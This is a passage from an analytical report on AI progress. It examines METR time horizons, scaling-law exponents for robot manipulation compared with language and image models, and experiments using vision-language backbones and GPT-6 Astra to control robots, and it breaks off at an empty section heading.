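Horizons have since become too long for the current tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours. Long tasks are scarce and hard to time. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged collection, only five have measured human times, and the rest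 have estimates.

METR revised the series again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

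Results from real work suggest shorter horizons. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, the results for both task lengths imply a 50% horizon of about 40 minutes in March and two and a half hours in October. The October horizon is far below 16 hours, but the increase since March amounts to a doubling roughly every four months.

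In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads OpenAI's results less favourably. He argues that at 80% success the horizon for real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He covers a shorter period and requires higher reliability, so both readings may be right. The software horizon is therefore a much less certain measure of what models can do at work than of how fast they improve on well-specified tasks.

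### Turning growth rates into years

A tenfold gain takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. That would take about 5.5 years at Tesla's 0.6 doublings a year and about 1.1 years at one doubling every four months. In 2025, the horizon for visual computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. If both kept doubling every four months, visual computer use was about two years (21 to 27 months) behind software.

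| Doubling time | Tenfold gain | 40-fold gain | 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 20 months | 5.5 years | 8.9 years | 11.1 years |

Unequal growth rates have a larger effect than a fixed delay. If one field's horizon doubles every four months and another's every 20 months, the ratio of the first to the second grows more than fivefold each year.

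METR's study covers vision only through video, but the ImageNet contest allows a rough comparison. Halving an error rate doubles the average number of correct answers between mistakes, much as halving Tesla's failure rate doubles the time between disengagements. After 2012, the winning ImageNet error rate halved about every 22 months, close to Tesla's doubling time of 20 months. Vision was widely regarded as fast-moving in those years, so a doubling time of 20 months looks slow mainly in comparison with recent language models.

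### Whether difficulty has a common unit

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, disputes that time can measure difficulty across different kinds of work. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. Shovelling out a canal, factoring an enormous number and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult in different ways. The essay also objects that METR's tasks all have precise criteria that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such criteria, so horizons may overstate what models can do on tasks without them.

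Readers who replied to the essay mostly defended the measure on practical grounds. One compared it to scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its resources grow. Nobody has derived those from first principles either, but they have predicted results well. Another thought METR's cross-domain study provided slight evidence against the objection, since several fields had doubling times of a few months. A sceptical reader replied that scaling laws have much more evidence behind them, and that it is unclear how far even they should constrain a forecast.

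The objection is strongest against comparisons of level, which depend heavily on whose times are used. In METR's own results on a set of real software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a model's horizon could differ by an order of magnitude depending on which group was timed. Growth rates are less affected. If everyone took twice as long over a field's tasks, all its horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the software series with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

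Growth rates still depend on how task length relates to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve to relate the two. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steeply. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, then rescaled the results, the new series almost matched METR's.

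Differences in the slope β can complicate comparisons between fields. Suppose models in two fields improve their odds of success tenfold on every task. The horizon doubles 3.8 times in a field with a slope of 0.6, but only 1.9 times in one with a slope of 1.2. The second field looks half as fast, although its models' odds improved by the same factor. One would want to know both slopes before comparing doubling times, but METR had no fitted slope for driving and only an assumed one for several benchmarks.

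The choice of fields, like the choice of tests within a field, probably makes progress look faster than it is. METR notes that nearly all of its evidence comes from tasks that are cheap to run and score. It found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but OSWorld was almost its only example of a field with short horizons. METR could not tell whether such fields usually catch up or stall.

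### Horizons for robots

METR's findings include no time horizon for robot manipulation. The study's appendix lists RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, among its data sources, with the length of recorded demonstrations used as the human time, but METR discusses no result for it. Driving is a poor substitute because manipulation requires touching objects, while driving is mainly a matter of avoiding them.

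A comparable series for robots is hard to find. In a later note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) mentions a horizon of only about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, at making coffee in the real world, but a single figure for one activity cannot show a trend. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a measure that looks similar, used on the manipulation benchmark CALVIN. A robot receives a chain of instructions, and its "average length" is the number it completes in order before its first mistake, averaged over attempts. This measure does not account for how long a person would need to carry out the instructions.

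The BEHAVIOR Challenge comes closer because its organisers know how long people take. If each job took a person 6.6 minutes, the 2025 average, and METR's slope of 0.6 applied, the 2026 runner-up's completion rate of 41.2% would imply a 50% horizon of a little over four minutes. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess, because the jobs added in 2026 may have a different average length and entrants trained on demonstrations of the same jobs they were tested on. The human times also come from people steering the simulated robot, which is slower than using one's hands.

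It is also uncertain whether length predicts difficulty in manipulation. *DexSuite* (2026) tested several learned policies on simulated tasks. ACT, the small imitation policy, succeeded in 89% of attempts at moving a pan, with a limit of 500 time steps. No policy succeeded in more than 16% of attempts at stacking objects, though the limit was only slightly longer, at 600 steps. Stacking appears to be harder because it requires handling one object after another, since policies often failed between the stages. Two tasks are weak evidence, but everyday experience suggests the same. Wiping a large table takes longer than wiping a small one but isn't much harder, and threading a needle is hard but takes only seconds. If manipulation resembles video understanding in this respect, a horizon in minutes would be misleading.

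Long robot demonstrations do not supply the missing measurements. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a person could solve each problem separately. By the same rule, Physical Intelligence's robot repeated a task that takes minutes when it made espresso for 13 hours. The run doesn't show that the robot could do a 13-hour job in which each step depends on the last.

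A 50% horizon is also a low standard, and METR notes that some work needs success rates above 98% before it is worth automating. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the four minutes estimated from BEHAVIOR would shrink to just over a second. That calculation extrapolates the curve well beyond any data. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than its entire software collection contains.

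## Scaling studies: what more data, parameters and compute buy in each field

Scaling studies measure how much a system improves when its developers add data, parameters or computing power (compute) without changing the method, whereas benchmark histories and time horizons measure progress per year. Scaling studies of robot manipulation help show whether more recordings could close much of the gap with language models or whether robots will also need better methods.

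### The power law and its exponent

In many deep-learning experiments, error falls along a power law. For data, the simplest form is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of data, L is the error, D_c is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^−α, whatever the starting point. With an exponent of 0.1, each doubling of the data removes about 7% of the error. With an exponent of 0.3, it removes about 19%.

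With a scaling exponent of α, cutting the error by a factor of r takes r^(1/α) times as much data, so small differences in the exponent greatly change how much data is needed. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data at an exponent of 0.1, ten times at 0.3 and four times at 0.5.

Researchers often add a constant E to the right-hand side for the error floor, which is the error that remains however much data developers add. Language has a floor because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A robot has one if, for example, its gripper cannot hold some of the objects.

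### Exponents in language, images and robotics

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues established that a language model's prediction loss falls as a power law with more data, parameters or compute. This loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The exponents were 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for compute. Later that year, Henighan and colleagues found larger exponents for models that generate images, and these varied with image size and encoding.

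Sartor and Thompson looked for similar curves in robotics, but only 13% of the 327 papers they examined compared success rates at different scales. For each comparison with at least three points, they fitted the failure rate with a separate power law that included a floor. The mean data exponent across 131 curves was −0.276 (95% confidence interval −0.317 to −0.236), where the negative sign means the failure rate falls as data grow.

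| Field | What the researchers measured | Data | Parameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Kaplan and colleagues) | Prediction loss, no floor | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.050 |
| Images (Henighan and colleagues) | Prediction loss, with a floor | – | 0.13–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Robotics (Sartor and Thompson, means) | Failure rate, with a floor | 0.276 | 0.246 | 0.141 |

The language and image figures also appear in Sartor and Thompson's paper, which lists Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent as the parameter exponent and vice versa. This does not affect the comparison, because both exponents are far below the robotics figures.

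The evidence behind the robotics averages is limited. In the typical comparison, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest. A power law with a floor has three adjustable values, so it can pass almost exactly through three points whether or not the underlying relation is a power law. This flexibility makes the good fits less impressive. The median curve explained 93% of the variation, against 60% for a straight line, which has only two adjustable values. The 131 curves also come from no more than 20 papers, so they are not independent, and the interval probably understates the true uncertainty.

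Selection may bias the averages too. Sartor and Thompson kept only the curves with exponents between −1 and 0, which were 87% of the total. This excluded cases where more data made a policy worse and cases where error fell unusually fast. They also suspect that researchers tend to report the tasks on which their policies succeed.

### Whether robotics scales faster than language

At these exponents, doubling the data cuts a robot policy's error by 17% but a language model's loss by only 6%. On this basis, Sartor and Thompson claim that robotics scales faster than language. They also find that robotics scales about as fast as image generation, and suggest this may be because robots use images and video heavily.

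But the exponents describe different quantities, and no fixed formula converts prediction loss into a failure rate. A model that predicts text slightly better may solve many more mathematics problems or no more at all, and Sartor and Thompson note that task performance is harder to predict from scale than loss is.

The comparison is even less fair if studies treat the floor differently. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable, and doubling the data removes 18% of the remaining 0.3. The total loss falls to about 1.95, a drop of less than 3%. For this same improvement, a researcher who subtracts the floor would report an exponent of about 0.28, and one who does not would report about 0.04.

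Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, Sartor and Thompson subtracted a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced the Chinchilla model in 2022, also fitted language models' loss with a floor and obtained a data exponent of 0.28, almost identical to the robotics average. This removes most of the reason to think that robotics scales faster, though it does not prove that the two fields scale equally fast, because the units still differ.

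### The cost of reliability

Across the comparisons that Sartor and Thompson collected, the best policy succeeded in 67% of attempts on average (the median was 70%). They point out that homes and factories often require 99% or more. Cutting the failure rate from 30% to 1% takes 30^(1/α) times as much data if the failure rate has no floor.

| Conditions | Curves | Mean exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to go from 30% to 1% |
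|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 131 | 0.276 | 12 times | 225,000 times |
| Simulated robots | 72 | 0.262 | 14 times | 435,000 times |
| Physical robots | 24 | 0.357 | 7 times | 14,000 times |
| Conditions seen in training | 15 | 0.389 | 6 times | 6,300 times |
| Conditions not seen in training | 27 | 0.155 | 87 times | 3.4 billion times |

A policy that fails in 30% of its attempts after 50 demonstrations would need about 11 million demonstrations to cut its failure rate to 1% if it improved at the overall average rate, or about 700,000 if it improved at the average rate for physical robots. The largest dataset Sartor and Thompson mention has 2.5 million demonstrations, spread over many tasks and robots.

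These factors are rough. Given the confidence interval for the overall mean, the 225,000 could be anywhere from about 46,000 to 1.8 million, and all the factors extrapolate far beyond the tenfold range of a typical experiment. They are also optimistic, because if the floor for a task is above 1%, no amount of data will get a policy down to 1%.

Policies improve much faster in the conditions they trained on than in unfamiliar ones. This matters most for general-purpose robots, which would constantly encounter new objects and rooms. Sartor and Thompson add that robotics papers often test policies in conditions that overlap with the training data, so a steep scaling curve may partly reflect memorisation, a problem LIBERO also had.

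### Variety and repetition

All of these curves measure data by the number of demonstrations, which assumes that each demonstration is equally useful. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption directly in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. In an unusually large academic experiment, they recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on physical robots.

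Most of the work concerned two tasks. The robot either poured water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster, or picked up a computer mouse and set it on a mouse pad, facing forward. For each task, the researchers recorded up to 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place, then with one object in each of 32 places, and finally in 32 places with a different object in each. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects, places or object-place pairs, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations.

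The researchers then tested every policy with objects or in places it had not seen. A tester gave up to three points for each step of the task, and the score, from 0 to 1, was the total divided by the maximum. To limit bias, they picked the policy for each trial at random and gave all the policies the same starting positions.

The gap between the score and 1 fell roughly as a power law. For pouring, the exponent was 0.70 for the number of objects, 0.84 for the number of places and 0.58 when both varied together. For the mouse task, the exponents were 0.70, 0.47 and 0.68. Lin and colleagues did not include a floor for the gap because they judged that six points per curve were too few to fit one as well. Sartor and Thompson fitted a floor to curves with as few as three points.

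Adding demonstrations without adding places or objects helped much less. Performance rose quickly and then levelled off, with no clear power law. The plateau came at about 400 demonstrations for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per place. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference when there were 16.

From this, Lin and colleagues concluded that data collectors should visit as many places as possible, use a new object in each, and record about 50 demonstrations there. They tested this approach on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in new places with new objects.

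The amount of extra data needed for reliability therefore depends greatly on what is counted. If the curves for places and objects together continued, reducing the gap from 0.30 to 0.01 would take about 150 times as many places for the mouse and 360 times as many for pouring, far less than the 225,000-fold increase in demonstrations implied by the average exponent. Lin and colleagues predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 places, each with its own object, for a score of 0.99. They have not tested this prediction, and a score of 0.99 does not mean a 99% success rate, because a failed attempt can still earn points.

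Each policy that Lin and colleagues trained does a single task, with new objects of a familiar kind. They did not study whether a policy can do a task it was never trained for, which they expect would require data from thousands of tasks.

### Experiments with thousands of hours

Several companies have since run scaling tests on robot policies for many tasks. Each tested its own models, and it is unclear whether anyone outside these companies has repeated the results.

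Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings for its GEN-0 model. The company pretrained copies of the model on different portions of the recordings, then trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on every set. Generalist AI reports that a power law describes this error well, but its account omits the exponents, so outsiders cannot compare them with those from other studies.

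It also measured success on physical robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were running. More pretraining again helped, and copies trained on all of the more than 550 hours of task recordings available did better than copies trained on 5.6 hours. Success peaked at 99% on some tasks, but only with large amounts of both pretraining and task recordings.

In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured success on physical robots throughout. Their company, Robbyant, trained LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation with nine types of two-armed robot, then tested it on 25 tasks with three types. Average success kept rising up to 20,000 hours with no sign of levelling off, though the researchers didn't fit an exponent to the trend. The trend was similar on each type of robot tested.

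Success rates can still be very low even when they have not stopped rising with scale. On the full set of 100 tasks, after further training on 130 demonstrations of each, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in only 17% of attempts, compared with 13% for π0.5. On several tasks, no policy succeeded. Wu and colleagues have released the model and the test data, so other laboratories can check these figures more easily than those for GEN-0.

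*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these tests, because it measures both prediction error and success at physical tasks for the same models. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi has over 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, but used only about 20,000 for the scaling test to save compute. The researchers pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of this 20,000-hour subset. Prediction error on held-out recordings was lower with more data. With the two smallest portions, the model overfitted, so this error began to rise again as training continued.

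They then gave every version the same further training on robot data and tested each one on four household tasks, such as packing a bag and putting away shoes, in homes and with objects it had not seen. The model succeeded in 26% of attempts without pretraining on movements, 53% after pretraining on 12.5% of the recordings, and 75% after pretraining on all of them.

Between the last two figures, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25% while the data grew eightfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.30. The last doubling alone, which raised the success rate by 6 percentage points, gives almost the same exponent. This exponent is twice Sartor and Thompson's average for unseen conditions and close to their average for all conditions. However, the training data included the four tasks, so only the places and objects were new.

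If that exponent held and the failure rate had no floor, cutting it from 25% to 1% would take about 40,000 times the data, or 800 million hours of recordings. One person recording 2,000 hours a year would need 400,000 years to collect that much. Xiaomi does not propose to reach a 99% success rate this way.

The starting failure rate would be lower for easier tasks and much higher for harder ones. The finished model succeeded in only 14% of attempts on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, though it was well ahead of the other policies in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

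### Parameters and compute

Adding parameters also helps, but mainly when there is enough data to train them. Generalist AI found that GEN-0 versions with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more pretraining, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. In unfamiliar homes, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 61% of attempts with about 2.6 billion parameters, 75% with 5 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. Prediction error differed less between model sizes than between amounts of data, and Guo and colleagues infer that data were the main constraint.

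The benefit of adding parameters also depends on which part of the model gets them. Lin and colleagues enlarged the part of their policy that processes images, and the score for pouring rose from 0.66 to 0.90. When they enlarged the part that generates movements, the score did not improve, and the largest version did slightly worse than the smallest.

The best evidence on compute comes from a study of world models, which predict the consequences of a robot's actions. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets. A separate network first condenses camera images into numerical features. The world model takes these features and the robot's next actions, and predicts the features that will follow. A search program controls the robot by trying many sequences of actions in the model and picking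 the one whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal.

The researchers fitted curves to the prediction errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters and used them to forecast the errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion. Few robotics studies test their scaling laws this way. A simple power law with a floor gave compute exponents of 0.151 for recordings from a physical robot and 0.103 for a simulated kitchen. Both are within the range that Henighan and colleagues found for images, where the fits also used prediction error and included a floor. The errors are in different units, but comparing them is fairer than comparing robots' failure rates with language models' loss. The comparison suggests that predicting a robot's surroundings scales about as well as predicting images.

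A curved law, in which the exponent itself changes with compute, gave better forecasts than the simple law. For the physical robot, the simple law's forecasts were off by 0.0020 and the curved law's by 0.0006, on errors of more than 0.2. Both laws are accurate over the range of the experiment, but the error approaches a floor of 0.182 under the simple law and 0.218 under the curved one. An exponent means little without its floor, because it describes how fast the error above that floor falls. Near the top of the range, at 10²² arithmetic operations, the curved law's local exponent is about 0.43, nearly three times the simple law's 0.151.

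According to the better-fitting law, the largest models are already close to the error floor, so more compute would help little unless the data or the training also changed. A change in training did lower the floor. The first models learned to predict only a couple of steps ahead from their own output, and small models often beat large ones at steering a simulated arm around an obstacle. The researchers then changed the last phase of training so that the models predicted ten steps ahead, from sharper images. Prediction error fell, and performance on the obstacle task began to improve steadily with compute.

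Three studies suggest that prediction error is an imperfect substitute for physical tests. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error was strongly linked to physical test results on simple movements, but only weakly on the obstacle task with the original training. Lin and colleagues report that prediction error on held-out recordings often did not track how well their policies performed on a real robot. Generalist AI found that some models with higher prediction error may be better starting points for reinforcement learning.

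On a physical arm, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting it and 27% at picking it up and placing it elsewhere. The 4-billion-parameter model managed 60%, 30% and 21%. Neither had task-specific training. Success generally increased with size, but the largest model was still far from reliable at one of the most basic manipulation tasks.

### GEN-1 as a test of extrapolation

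Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (April 2026) reports an average success rate of 99% on three tasks where GEN-0 had averaged 64%, a gain that scaling curves for data would not have predicted. Success rose from 50% to 99% at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, from 81% to 99% at folding boxes and from 62% to 99% at packing phones. After pretraining, the model trained on about one hour of robot data for each task.

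Meanwhile, the pretraining data grew about 1.9 times, from 270,000 hours to a little over 500,000. At the average data exponent of 0.276, this should have reduced the failure rate from 36% to about 30%. Even the steepest exponent that Lin and colleagues measured, 0.84 for the number of places, would have reduced it only to about 21%. A drop from 36% to 1% would require an exponent of 5.8, about 20 times the average.

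The conclusion does not depend on the exact number of hours. Even if the data had grown to a million hours, the average exponent would still predict a failure rate of about 25%.

Suppose a task consists of 100 movements and fails if any one of them does. Success in 64% of attempts then requires an error rate of about 0.45% per movement, and success in 99% requires 0.01%. The error per movement would have to fall about 44-fold, so a modest improvement in each movement would not explain the large improvement over the whole task.

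Recovery from mistakes is a better candidate. If a robot fails 36% of the time but always notices, and can start again with the same chance of success, its failure rate after five tries is 0.36⁵, or 0.6%, so its success rate would exceed 99% without any improvement at a single try. A real robot may not notice a mistake or may crush the box, but the example shows how a new ability can raise the success rate far above what one would extrapolate from a scaling curve. Generalist describes such recoveries by GEN-1. When a washer slipped in the robot's grip, it would put the washer down and grasp it again, push it partly into a slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand.

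The company credits changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, as well as data. It also used more compute. It calls GEN-1 a system rather than just a model. Because it changed all of these at once and published no breakdown, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. But method and post-training must account for most of the gain, unless success rises far more steeply with data than anyone has measured.

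These results need some caution because Generalist chose the tasks, ran the tests and did not state how many attempts each percentage is based on. It reports long runs without a failure, including more than 200 vacuum cleaners and 200 boxes. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would complete 200 attempts without a failure about 13% of the time, so runs of that length are compatible with the claim. A policy that succeeded 64% of the time would have virtually no chance of such a run. Generalist also says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that certain uses would need higher success rates or speeds.

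A forecast from data alone assumes that developers will keep using today's methods. GEN-1 suggests that this assumption is much too pessimistic for repetitive tasks that a robot can practise, and the 225,000-fold figure should not be used to estimate when robots will become reliable at them. There is a precedent in language models, where better methods have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months.

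GEN-1 is much weaker evidence of how a general-purpose robot would perform in an unfamiliar home. Its reported gains came after further training on each task, whereas the low exponent for unseen conditions applies to situations where a policy has had no such training. Forecasters also can't extrapolate from a single jump in reliability without knowing how often such jumps occur, and robotics has no long record of policies trained on the same data with different methods.

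## Experiments on whether language and vision progress carries over to robots

Forecasts based on robot scaling curves assume that robots improve by learning from more robot data. If robots also benefit from advances in language and vision, those forecasts underestimate how fast robots will improve, and the pace of robotics depends partly on the pace of the other two fields. Several experiments from the autumn of 2026 measured how much progress in language and vision carries over to robots.

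### Four ways to use a general model in a robot

The most common approach is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone. The backbone can already recognise objects and follow instructions, so the policy mainly has to learn movement from the robot data.

A language model can also act as a planner for a separately trained policy. It breaks an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps, and the policy carries out each one. The planner contributes general knowledge, but the robot can still do only what the policy has learned.

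Video models offer another source of knowledge, because they learn how scenes change over time. A developer can have one generate a video of a task and train a second network to infer the movements that would produce each change between frames. Newer systems, called world action models, predict images and movements together. So far this approach performs about as well as a vision-language backbone. In simulated tests that the robotics company Galbot reported in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), DreamZero, which is based on a video model, succeeded in 17 of 50 attempts, and π0.5, which has a vision-language backbone, succeeded in 18.

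Finally, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) can itself control the robot. It receives camera images and outputs a target position for the gripper as numbers. After ordinary control software moves the arm there, the model receives new images and repeats the process. It can also write a program that controls the robot.

### ScaleVLA: larger backbones, same action head

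Yu and colleagues tested how much a policy gains from a larger backbone. They used Qwen3-VL with 2 and 32 billion parameters, Cosmos-Reason2 with 2, 8 and 32 billion, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 552 billion. They froze every backbone, so robot training changed only the action head, the network that turns the backbone's features into movements. Within each test, the action heads had the same design, started from the same random values and trained on the same demonstrations.

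The researchers train the action head with flow matching. They mix a demonstrated movement A with random noise ε to get (1 − τ)ε + τA, where τ runs from 0 to 1, and the head learns to predict the difference A − ε. To act, the head starts from pure noise and uses its predictions to turn the noise into a short sequence of movements in four steps.

The table gives success rates in percent. It shows both results as a range where two backbones have the same size. RoboCasa tests a robot arm in unfamiliar simulated kitchens, and DexJoCo tests two robot hands with fingers.

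| Test | 2B | 8B | 32B | 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all demonstrations | 90.7–91.2 | 93.7 | 93.6–94.0 | 96.1 |
| LIBERO-PRO | 23.3–29.3 | 31.3 | 22.8–30.1 | 45.1 |
| LIBERO Goal, 5 demonstrations per task | 39.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
| LIBERO Goal, 10 demonstrations | 55.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| LIBERO Goal, 50 demonstrations | 85.6 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| LIBERO Long, 10 demonstrations | 56.0 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 75.0 |
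| LIBERO Long, 50 demonstrations | 82.4 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
| RoboCasa, 30 demonstrations | 22.4–23.2 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations | 42.8–45.2 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 54.9 |
| DexJoCo, randomised objects | 31.9–37.1 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 42.1 |

The largest backbone saves the most data when demonstrations are scarce. On LIBERO Goal, it did better with 10 demonstrations per task (87.8%) than a 2B backbone did with 50 (85.6%). On the longer tasks of LIBERO Long, it did worse with 10 (75.0%) than the 2B backbone did with 50 (82.4%). When every backbone had 50 demonstrations per task, the largest one's advantage over the next best disappeared on both suites. On RoboCasa, however, its lead grew from about 5 points to 9 as demonstrations increased.

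The large backbone's advantage also comes partly from stopping training early. With five demonstrations per task on LIBERO Goal, training eight times as long raised the 2B policy from 39.4% to 69.6%, while the 552B policy stayed at about 77%, so the gap shrank from 38 points to 8. A developer with few demonstrations but plenty of computing time would therefore gain much less from the large backbone than the headline comparison suggests.

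Size is also a doubtful explanation for the gains. On LIBERO-PRO, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters lowered Qwen3-VL's score from 29.3% to 22.8%, and Cosmos-Reason2 did no better with 32 billion than with 8 billion. Since a sixteenfold increase brought no consistent benefit, it would be surprising if the next seventeenfold increase added 14 points by itself. DeepSeek's model comes from a different family with different training. On RoboCasa it also passed 568 tokens per observation to the action head, compared with 212 for the others, so the action head may have received more detail about the scene. Yu and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

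The charger test on a physical robot also included a policy that used the backbone of π0.5, which is small but which Physical Intelligence had trained on a large amount of robot data. This policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 9 for the 552B policy and 4 for the 2B policy. When the charger or power strip had moved, it succeeded in 7 of 15 attempts and the 552B policy in 8 of 15. These differences are too small to show which of the two is better. For this task, pretraining a small backbone on robot data may help about as much as using a frontier backbone without that pretraining.

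From the usual starting position, the robot failed only while aligning or inserting the plug. In successful attempts, this stage took a median of 58 seconds with the largest backbone and more than 80 with the others. Pretraining on images and text can therefore help with a task that involves contact, at least when the policy is also trained on demonstrations of that task. Here there were 303 recordings, 132 of which showed only the insertion.

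### Learning from other robot tasks

Knowledge also carries over from one robot task to another. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute compared policies pretrained on many robot tasks with policies trained on a single task. The institute ran about 1,800 physical and 47,000 simulated trials, far more than most robotics studies. After further training on the chosen task, the pretrained policies were more successful than the single-task policies and needed only a fraction of the demonstrations.

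This is good evidence that pretraining helps, but the benefit came from robot recordings, so it doesn't show that progress in language or vision carries over to robots. Xiaomi's policy, built on Qwen3-VL, likewise did better in unfamiliar homes after pretraining on more recorded movements. General models can also help less directly. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a vision-language model captioned more than 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks, which would have been prohibitively slow by hand.

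### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promoted the model for computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. Within weeks, robotics researchers were using it to control robots. Galbot compared three arrangements in simulation: the learned policy π0.5 alone, Astra alone, and Astra reviewing the policy's proposed movements and replacing those it classified as wrong.

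| Simulated test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: one arm, mostly picking and placing | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboDojo: ten two-armed tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboCasa365: mobile robot in kitchens | 23% | 33% | 39% |
| Hands with fingers (average progress, 0–100) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

Astra, which OpenAI did not present as a robot controller, succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts on RoboLab without any training on the tasks. In RoboCasa365, it completed 14 of 25 jobs that required unfamiliar combinations of kitchen skills, while π0.5 completed one. π0.5 did better on single skills it had been trained on, with 13 successes to Astra's 7.

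Astra did worst on tasks that required the fingers to coordinate. In some trials, Galbot started with an object already in the robot's hand and had Astra rotate it. A policy trained for this by reinforcement learning kept a cylinder within the required tolerance for 77% of the time steps, while Astra did so for 0.5%. With a box, Astra never lost its grip but turned the box too slowly. Rotating an object requires some fingers to let go and move while the others hold on, but Astra mostly kept its existing grasp.

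Combining Astra with the π0.5 policy gave the best results on three of the four tests, even though π0.5 supplied most of the movements. In RoboDojo, 86% of the movement steps came from π0.5 unchanged. A few corrections at the right moment, such as moving the wrist towards an object that had slipped, were apparently enough to triple π0.5's success rate.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) directly tests whether planning by Astra improves the robot policy π0.5. When Astra only set subgoals and did not check π0.5's movements, the pair succeeded in 5.8% of RoboDojo attempts, no better than the 6.9% for π0.5 alone. When Astra reviewed the movements before the robot made them, success rose to as much as 25.8%. A better planner is thus of little use if the robot policy cannot carry out the steps.

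Astra scored much higher in the same study when the researchers changed the conditions. Astra first examined the demonstrations that other policies train on and wrote notes, reference movements and code for its own use. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model uses new information without changing its parameters. The researchers then allowed up to ten times the usual number of movements. With both changes, Astra succeeded in 81.9% of RoboDojo attempts, compared with about 16% for a simple version without either. Astra's score on RoboDojo therefore means little without the test conditions. The higher figure also depends on a simulator that pauses while the model computes and in which most failed attempts carry no penalty.

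### Results on physical robots

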